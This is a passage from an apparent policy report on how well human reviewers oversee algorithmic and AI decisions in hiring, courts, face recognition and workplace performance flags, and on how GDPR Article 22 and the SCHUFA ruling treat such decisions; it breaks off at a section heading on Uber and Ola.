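But the adjustments didn't make the forecasts more accurate. A third experiment randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. Those who could adjust freely made larger errors than those who couldn't adjust at all, while those limited to 10 percentiles did about as well as the unaltered model. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people often made the forecasts worse, but argue that allowing adjustments may still be worthwhile if people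 would otherwise ignore the model. An employer can order staff to follow a model, though participants who had no choice were less satisfied with the process.

Some of this reluctance may have little to do with algorithms. In a further experiment with about 2,000 participants, the researchers offered some people the model's forecasts and others the forecasts of another person, describing both as equally inaccurate. When participants could not adjust the forecasts, 46 per cent of those offered the model chose it over their own judgement, compared with 21 per cent of those offered the other person. People seem to dislike deferring to anyone, and in this task they disliked deferring to another person more than to a model.

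### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An algorithm that people trust may cause a different problem. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because it gives its users less reason to pay attention.

In his model, a reviewer can follow the AI or examine the case herself. Examining it always gives her the right answer but takes effort. Suppose that effort cancels out a fifth of the value of a correct decision, so that a checked case is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to her. If the AI is 75 per cent likely to be right, she checks, and all her decisions are correct. If an upgrade makes it 85 per cent likely to be right, she is better off following it, and 15 decisions in 100 are wrong.

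To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform. Each looked at 44 applications for a software job and decided which candidates were good enough at maths to interview. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI whose recommendations were right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or all of the time. He told those with an AI how accurate it was.

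Recruiters with any of the AIs did better than those without one. Those with the 75 per cent AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, and made more accurate assessments. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, but not on the share of correct decisions alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the results very differently. By his account, recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the worse AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. Copying the better AI would have made them right 85 per cent of the time, so by this measure they gave too much weight to their own opinions.

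That seems the better reading of these figures. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes an effort finds the right answer, but his recruiters, working unaided, were right less often than either AI. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two groups would replicate. The instructions gave a higher percentage for the better AI and also described it in warmer words, so it is unclear what the recruiters were responding to. The experiment predates today's language models, but whatever the type of AI, a reviewer has to pay attention and be able to tell which recommendations are wrong.

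### Reviewers and biased recommendations

Organisations also count on reviewers to catch discrimination. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

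The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override the AI.

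In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people use simulated AI recommendations to choose between job applicants of different races. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, participants picked equally qualified white and non-white applicants at equal rates. But when the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time.

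This could happen even to a careful reviewer. If two applicants are equally good, choosing either is defensible, so no single recommendation looks wrong. The bias appears only when someone counts who was chosen across many decisions, which a reviewer looking at one case at a time doesn't do.

Recruiters doing their ordinary jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did rather better. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy, with names, photographs and gender hidden. Since 2023 they have also been able to start with 100 candidates recommended by an AI. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the results for 58,765 vacancies. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances and a lower number means women were less likely to be selected.

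| How candidates were selected | Women's chance ÷ men's chance |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with nobody reviewing them | 0.699 |
| Recruiters searching without the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list, then searched | 0.854 |

Recruiters who used the list partly corrected its bias. The ratio was 0.791 for the people they contacted from the list and 0.876 for those they found afterwards in their own searches. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations first improved those searches.

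Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the list, partly based on the industry, so the comparison isn't a randomised experiment. The AI's own top recommendations were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699). The type of vacancy may therefore explain some of the improvement. The ratios also cover everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job, so they don't show how recruiters treated equally qualified men and women.

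These recruiters may have done better than the participants in the two experiments because their task left much of the selection to them. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy, chosen from a long list and their own searches. A team leader who receives a finished recommendation to warn Ines has much less to do, and could more easily leave its bias uncorrected.

### Stricter settings and harder mistakes

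Reviewers can miss a machine's mistake without trusting the machine. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 untrained volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each volunteer saw twelve pairs, nine of which showed different people whom a commercial face-recognition system would wrongly match at one of its settings. The volunteers never saw the system's answer, so it couldn't sway them.

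A face-recognition system gives each pair of faces a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the remaining ones are between people whom the system scores as very similar. The volunteers judged 8.5 per cent of the false matches to be the same person when the threshold was in the lowest range, and 21 per cent when it was in the highest.

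The strict setting is still safer overall. In a million comparisons of different people, about 900 pairs would score in the loosest range and about nine in the strictest. At the volunteers' error rates, reviewers would wrongly accept about 77 of the 900 and two of the nine. The real numbers might be lower, because the researchers picked the most similar pairs in each range. But reviewers are less likely to catch a false match at the strict setting, and missing even one can be serious in police work.

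Reviewers could also do harm by rejecting genuine matches. The volunteers missed a third of them, although these pairs were also difficult, and seeing so many pairs of different people may have made the volunteers expect another mismatch.

The same thing could happen with Ines's grader. An update might remove the absurd marks that any team leader would notice and leave only wrong marks that look reasonable until somebody listens to the call. The company would have fewer errors, but its reviewers would find a smaller share of them.

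### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI, and people working with the AI did the same task. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

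One of the tasks was to spot fake hotel reviews. People on their own were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. A company that compared only the 69 with the 55 would see that its staff did better with the AI, but might not notice that the AI was more accurate without them.

Suppose the team leader would have got 65 of the 100 decisions right without advice. With advice she gets 76, because following the software improves on her own judgement. That is still four fewer than the 80 the software gets alone, because only 8 of her 20 overrides are correct. When a decision is yes or no, overrides improve on the software only if more than half of them are right.

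People who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at knowing when to override it. In another of the experiments, people classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Across the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, such as text, though far fewer experiments tested content creation.

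These are averages, mostly for older systems. An organisation also may not know whether its staff or its software will be better, and finding out takes a test with known right answers. Still, the analysis undermines the common assumption that two sources of judgement must be at least as good as one.

### AI assistance in debt cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a better result. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor without a contest, which is called a default judgment. Court staff are supposed to check the paperwork first, and at the Los Angeles Superior Court they have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and concluded that it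 should have refused 4 per cent of them outright and reduced the amount in another 10 per cent.

The researchers built an assistant from a language model. For each requirement it recommends an answer and quotes the passage in the file that supports it. They then trained 66 law students to review these cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Those students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time over it. These are the shares of correct answers:

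| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
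| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The AI was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. In the meta-analysis, when AI outperformed people working alone, people working with AI usually did worse than the AI alone. Here, students with the AI were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues could not show that this difference was more than chance. The evidence that students did better with the AI than without it is much stronger.

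The students showed some automation bias. In some cases they accepted a wrong recommendation about a requirement that students without the AI had judged correctly. But they caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its advice helped them more than it hurt them.

The quotations probably helped a lot. A case file averages about 55 pages, so finding one date can take several minutes, while checking a quoted line takes seconds. The paper cites research in which an AI's free-form explanations, by contrast, made people rely more on its wrong answers. A team leader could check in the same way whether Ines's line had dropped, if the grader pointed her to that moment in the transcript. Quotations would help less with a mark for politeness, because no single line shows whether 66 is the right number.

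Law students who have ten minutes per case may also behave differently from court staff who have four minutes. A tired attorney might find the quotations helpful, or might stop opening the files.

### Green's objection to human oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. People don't reliably distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, and they introduce errors of their own.

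He concludes that such policies can be harmful as well as ineffective, because they legitimise flawed tools. Suppose a benefits agency couldn't defend letting an inaccurate system cut off people's payments, but the system becomes acceptable once an official has to approve each case. If the official rarely catches an error, claimants are little safer than before, the public has a false sense of security, and the agency can blame a junior employee for the system's mistakes.

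Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that its planned oversight would work. The public would then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. So an agency could no longer rely on a promise of human review to make up for an algorithm's faults without evidence that the review catches them.

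The experiments with biased recommendations support his first claim. The debt study shows that the claim doesn't hold for every task, but this doesn't count against his proposal, because such an experiment would provide much of the evidence he wants from a court before it adopts the assistant. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test. If they couldn't have added a reviewer, some agencies would no doubt have given up a bad tool, while others might have used it without one.

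A stronger worry is that Green's proposal requires justification for new tools but not for existing practice. The Los Angeles court made its mistakes without an AI, and its rushed four-minute reviews would continue for as long as it took to justify the assistant. Green could reply that the justification should compare the tool with current practice, including its faults. That seems right, but somebody would have to measure those faults, and overstretched institutions rarely do.

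He was writing about governments. A broadband company has no voters to ask, but its staff are probably the nearest equivalent. Under a similar rule, the company would have to show Ines and her colleagues, before the first warning, that the grader suits the job and that team leaders catch its mistakes in the time they have.

### Managers who know the worker

In all the hiring and court experiments, the reviewers judged strangers. Ines's team leader remembers the billing calls and will have to work with Ines after the warning. This could make the team leader a better or worse reviewer than the experiments suggest.

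A reviewer may have information that the software lacks, which can make a large difference. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could change a statistical forecast. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. A plausible reason is that people made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they were tinkering.

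This complicates the lesson of the maths-test experiments, in which letting people make small adjustments was enough to keep them happy and did little harm. Participants had the same nine facts that the model used, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when a forecaster has more information than the model uses. If the company let team leaders change a score by at most half a point, they couldn't fully correct Ines's score for a three-hour phone outage, which was worth 2.7 points.

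Staff in a real workplace have also caught faulty scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave each report a risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong for a time, and call workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they didn't depend on the score alone.

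Knowing the worker can also bias a reviewer, however. In the sales forecasts, upward changes helped less than downward ones because staff were too optimistic, and a team leader who likes Ines might be too optimistic about her as well. Supervisors' ratings already depend a lot on who gives them. Nobody will tell the team leader which of her overrides were mistakes, whereas participants in the experiments often found out how accurate their judgements had been.

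She may also override the software too often for the agents who sit near her, and approve whatever it recommends for night-shift agents, about whom she knows little besides their scores.

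## What makes human review effective and how to test it

A company that wants a person to check every warning has to decide what information the reviewer sees, how much time they get, and what happens when they disagree with the warning. Choices like these probably explain part of why reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes in the Los Angeles debt experiment but followed biased advice in the hiring experiments.

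### Four things a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. A person can reliably reduce risk only if she has the power to change the outcome (causal power), knows enough to see what is wrong and what would fix it (epistemic access), can carry out what she decides (self-control), and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The paper counts a reviewer as effective if and only if she meets all four conditions well enough for her particular job.

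The conditions are easiest to tell apart when only one is missing. Suppose four team leaders at the broadband company each review a warning based on two dropped calls.

Amir reads the transcripts, spots the dropped calls and clicks "override", but the button only adds a comment to the file, and the software issues the warning anyway. The override is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", and it gives him no power over the outcome.

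Beth can cancel any warning, but her screen shows only the score. She can't find out that the line dropped, however alert and fair-minded she is.

Carl noticed the dropped calls in the morning and meant to cancel the warning. But by the end of a fourteen-hour shift, he was so tired that he clicked "approve all" out of habit. He had the power to cancel it, the relevant facts and the right intention, but not enough self-control to follow through.

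Dana sees the dropped calls, is alert and could cancel the warning, but she approves it because her bonus depends on how many warnings she issues.

Each of them needs a different remedy. Training would not help Amir, and Dana would still approve bad warnings if she had more time per case. Real cases are less clear-cut, since a tired reviewer also takes in fewer facts.

Power, knowledge and self-control are also roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility. Dana is therefore responsible for the bad warning, while Amir and Beth are not, even if their names are on it. People in Amir's position seem to feel this difference. In an experiment where people oversaw a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash.

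Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because the amount varies from job to job. Their conditions can help a company design a review, but they don't measure how many bad warnings its reviewers catch.

### Dividing the work between several people

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later framework that two of the same researchers worked on, covers the whole organisation. It defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so well-equipped reviewers who do neither would not count as effective.

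The framework's knowledge condition has three parts: the relevant information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. Suppose the phone system records a dropped line as "code 7". The company might hide the code from the team leader, she might scroll past it, or she might think it means that Ines hung up. For someone to intervene, the framework also requires that they be capable of acting and that a suitable action be feasible.

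It also separates three layers of oversight and illustrates them with a hiring example. An AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks the sound and the transcription errors for each applicant, and can ignore the score and assess the person herself. A technician watches for scores drifting apart between groups of applicants. Compliance officers decide whether the problems referred to them amount to unfairness, and they or the technician can stop the system.

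This division makes someone responsible for looking for bias across many cases. But when Gaube and colleagues wrote down who did what, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The manager also has to fill posts quickly, and reassessing applicants slows her down. Sterz and colleagues warn about this kind of role conflict.

Gaube and colleagues filled in their planning template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These examples show that people can use the template in different fields, but not that using it helps organisations make fewer mistakes.

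### A thousand flags and a healthy-looking override rate

Suppose that a large employer's software flags 1,000 workers a month for poor performance, and that 100 of the flags are wrong. Its reviewers decide as follows:

| | Reviewers cancel the flag | Reviewers uphold it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong flags | 40 | 60 |
| 900 correct flags | 45 | 855 |

The reviewers override the software 85 times, or in 8.5 per cent of cases. Of these overrides, 40 correct an error and 45 introduce one, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 105. The override rate still looks healthy, because it is close to the 10 per cent of flags that are wrong.

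Review could still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of error don't do the same harm. It saves 40 people from an undeserved penalty and wrongly clears 45 others, so before counting the reviewers' time it pays if:

40 × cost of wrongly penalising someone > 45 × cost of wrongly clearing someone

The first cost must therefore be more than 1.125 times the second. Most people would probably accept that it is for a written warning, and certainly for a dismissal.

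Paying reviewers means each rescue must be worth more to justify the review. Suppose the employer has two reviewers who each work 120 hours a month at £25 an hour, for a total of £6,000. If wrongly clearing someone costs £100, the 45 mistaken overrides cost another £4,500. Each of the 40 rescues must then be worth more than £262.50. A wrongful dismissal easily costs more than that, but an unnecessary coaching session may not.

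None of this is visible in the override rate. Three very different teams could produce the same 85 overrides:

| Reviewers | Wrong flags cancelled | Correct flags cancelled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| The team above | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Cancelling at random | 8 or 9 | 76 or 77 | 168 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software assurance, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that somebody who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing. The comparison is a sensible way to catch reviewers who almost never override the machine. But reviewers who cancel its flags at random would also pass, which is presumably why the paper also recommends measuring the share of known faults that reviewers catch.

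A very low override rate is suspicious but ambiguous. In Catalonia, officials who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, reportedly disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 18 per cent of the prisoners the tool rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials may well be approving its ratings without much thought. Still, a group in which 18 per cent reoffend could be riskier than other prisoners, so the figures don't prove that officials should have disagreed more often.

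A signature is even weaker evidence, since Carl's and Dana's approvals would also be signed. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see a similar weakness in checklists. An auditor can confirm that reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button, but the employer above could pass all three checks and still miss 60 of the 100 wrong flags.

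### Judging before seeing the score

Reviewers can keep their judgement independent by recording it before the software shows its own. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI, which was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

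| | Judged before seeing the AI's assessment | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the case where the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Right in both cases where the AI was correct | 35% | 63% |

So seeing the advice first pulled people towards it whether it was right or wrong. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging first also protected people from wrong advice. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen the AI's advice.

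The protection didn't last once people saw the AI's answer. In the first experiment, the people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43 per cent then gave the right answer, compared with 34 per cent of the other group when they faced the same choice, and the difference could be chance. People may be more likely to adopt the AI's answer when they feel unsure. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident and 36 per cent when most confident.

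A company that adopts this design should therefore keep the first judgement on record and send disagreements to a second person, so that the reviewer can't change her judgement to match the software's without anyone noticing. If only flagged workers reach the reviewer, she knows what the software recommends before she opens the file. The company could hide this by mixing in workers whom the software didn't flag. Adding 200 of them to the 1,000 would take the reviewers some time, but they might also find poor performance that the software had missed.

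### Evidence from outside the system

A reviewer who reads only what the software read can catch a mistake in its reasoning, but she will struggle to notice a missing fact. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) makes this point about SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. An AI that compares the documents in a file might notice that a caseworker miscopied a wage from a payslip, but it can't notice a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file points to it.

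AI reviewers of scientific papers have the same weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper.

For Ines's team leader, outside evidence would include the log of phone outages, the rota and Ines's own account. Asking her for it before the warning takes effect might take five minutes, and would bring out the facts that otherwise emerge only on appeal. The best evidence that such information helps comes from the studies of sales forecasters and child welfare workers who knew things their software didn't. These studies are encouraging, but neither randomly assigned which reviewers got the extra information.

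A second opinion from the same AI doesn't count as outside evidence. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older model, sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into 21 topics, using eight different set-ups. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same topic, but the human coders chose a different one. If the coders were right, a reviewer who saw only the questions where the set-ups disagreed would have missed more than half of the main set-up's errors.

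### Time, and which cases get it

Two reviewers with 120 hours each can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each of the 1,000 flags, which can be plenty. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check the income in a benefit case, and about seven and a half minutes to check more of the file.

The time available for review isn't nearly enough for a case like Ines's. If each of her twenty transcripts takes three minutes to read, a full check takes an hour, but her team leader has time to read only four. If she picks four at random, she has a 37 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the two dropped calls. A careful reviewer with no automation bias can therefore still miss most wrong flags.

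Time pressure can also make people rely more on AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice from the AI led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. A time limit didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

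Having reviewers check too many items in too little time can also reduce their motivation. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses.

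The employer could instead spend an hour on each of 240 flags. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong flags in that group. If the employer picks the 240 at random, about 24 will be wrong and reviewers will catch 19, fewer than half of the 40 they caught by skimming everything. To match the 40, the group would have to contain 50 wrong flags, about twice the usual share. Selective review therefore catches more wrong flags than skimming only if the employer can tell which flags are doubtful. Even then, the other 760 workers would have no reviewer.

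Chohlas-Wood's simulation compares ways of choosing which SNAP cases to review. A statistical model can rank cases by their risk of error, but reviewers still have to search each one. An AI can point to a specific discrepancy, which is quicker to check. Under the study's main assumptions, reviewing by risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining the two. Those assumptions include an AI that flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in the file, with 80 per cent of its flags correct. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that AI's ability to find SNAP errors effectively is largely unproven.

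The popular rule of sending a case to a person whenever the AI seems unsure can be arbitrary. Yorke applied one confidence threshold to all eight set-ups, whose accuracy ranged only from 68 to 70 per cent. The rule would have sent 0.9 per cent of the answers to a reviewer under one set-up and 41 per cent under another. An employer who reworded a prompt could see far fewer cases sent for review and mistakenly think that the software had improved. Checking a random sample of the cases that the rule lets through would reveal the problem.

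### Reviewers who disagree

Even a reviewer with time and evidence may keep quiet if disagreeing is risky. Sterz and colleagues argue that having to file a report after each override could deter people from overriding, even when they know the software is wrong. They don't report an experiment on this, but it fits the earlier calculation of a team leader's expected blame.

Reviewers seem to respond to who is watching. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them, perhaps because they wanted to look competent. A manager who queries every override could easily make reviewers rely on the AI more.

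This is in tension with the earlier advice to make reviewers name a specific fact before they override. The simplest answer is to ask for an equally short reason whether they accept or override. Writing "The line dropped on calls 4 and 11" to override takes no longer than writing "I read six transcripts and the marks look right" to accept. Employers should also avoid targets for the number of cases cleared, which Gaube and colleagues say can reward quick acceptance of the AI's output.

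### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To find out how many wrong flags its reviewers catch, the employer needs wrong flags that it already knows about. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether the screeners notice.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's judgement in science, has steps that would also suit a workplace. The tester independently establishes the right answer, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known error. An employer could take the record of someone who clearly met the standard, change the name, mark two dropped calls as hang-ups so that the score falls below the threshold, and put the case in the review queue. The employer would tell reviewers that such tests happen, but not which cases are tests.

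The number of planted errors depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95 per cent confidence interval, the standard formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected catch rate and d is the margin of error. With a catch rate of 40 per cent and a margin of 10 points, n = 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01, or about 93. Finding 93 wrong flags among real cases would mean thoroughly re-examining about 930 cases, because only one in ten is wrong. Planting 16 errors a month would provide enough in six months and add less than 2 per cent to the workload. After one month, though, the margin would be 24 points, which is far too wide to judge the team. Comparing the two reviewers would take about 93 planted errors for each.

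The catch rate is also easy to inflate, since a reviewer who cancelled every flag would score 100 per cent. The employer must measure mistaken overrides too. There are only 85 overrides a month, so an experienced colleague could re-examine all of them, or a random sample, and count the correct flags that reviewers cancelled.

Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. Litvak acknowledges not knowing how the experiment's errors compare with those in real papers. An employer could base its planted errors on past appeals, and should include omissions, such as an outage missing from the file. The employer can't easily plant an unfair mark for politeness, because experts may disagree about the right mark. Tests with invented workers also can't show how a team leader treats somebody she knows.

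Langer and colleagues warn that such tests need time and expertise, that their results may not transfer to other settings, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them after the software or the staff change. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing when it doesn't give a clear answer. That is reasonable for a firm with 20 flags a month, which would see only about two wrong ones and could properly re-examine every case instead of testing. An employer with 1,000 flags a month has less reason to rely on a checklist, because it could meet every item while its reviewers missed most of the errors.

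## Data protection law and the solely automated decision

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. The main European Union text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with four articles that are more permissive.

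Both the EU and UK versions depend on who took the decision. If Ines's team leader decided to warn her, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the software decided and the team leader only signed, the company needs a specific legal justification in the EU, and in the UK it owes Ines certain safeguards. Whether the review works is a separate question, because a reviewer who misses most of the wrong flags may still have decided every case in the legal sense.

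### From a French law of 1978 to Article 22

France's data protection act of January 1978 contained an early version of the rule. It barred courts from using an automated profile of someone's personality as a basis for judging their behaviour. Public bodies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for such a judgement. The act also let people find out and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

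The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the idea to every member state. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated "certain personal aspects" of a person, and its first example was performance at work. Directives take effect through national laws, and this provision produced few court cases. The GDPR applies directly, and a company that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

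### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision" or "solely", so courts have had to work out how early in a process a decision can occur. In guidance adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned organisations against inventing human involvement to escape Article 22. They said the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any real influence on the result, the authorities still regard the decision as solely automated.

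A legal effect changes someone's rights or status. Dismissing Ines would have a legal effect because it would end her contract. The GDPR's introductory recitals give two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. It is less clear whether a written warning would qualify. A warning that costs Ines her bonus or brings her a step closer to dismissal is much more likely to qualify than a note on her file that nobody acts on.

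When all three conditions hold, the organisation may take the decision only under one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Employers can rarely rely on consent, because a worker who fears for her job isn't free to refuse. The authorities also read the contract exception narrowly. They accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to draw up a shortlist, but a call centre whose software recommends forty warnings a week could have somebody read them.

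An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards. A solely automated decision can use special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin and trade union membership, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

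Article 15 gives people access to their data and, where Article 22 applies, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Much of the litigation has been about this right, because workers and borrowers need to know how a system reached a result before they can challenge it.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

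The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no further action, so OQ went to court, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as C-634/21. The Court had to decide whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if someone else then used it to grant or refuse a contract.

In December 2023 the court held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision, where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every instance. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a calculation. They also read Article 22, which speaks of a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody objects. This settled an older argument about whether people have to claim the right.

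The court's main practical reason for treating the score as the decision was that borrowers would otherwise have no way to get an explanation of it. The bank takes the final step but can't explain the score, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. SCHUFA does know, but argued that it owed no explanation because it took no decision. The ruling places the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information.

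The drawback is that SCHUFA's obligations now depend on how its customers behave. If one bank refuses everyone below a certain score and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the same calculation could count as a decision only in the first case, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. The court also didn't say how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. "Almost every instance" is enough, but it is unclear whether 80 per cent of instances would be.

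The reasoning also extends to recruitment. A supplier that rates job applicants red, yellow or green could be taking the decisions itself if its clients reject nearly every applicant rated red. The managers in the hiring-test study made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made, so a court might well find that the ratings had informed their decisions but not determined them.

### Uber, Ola and symbolic human involvement

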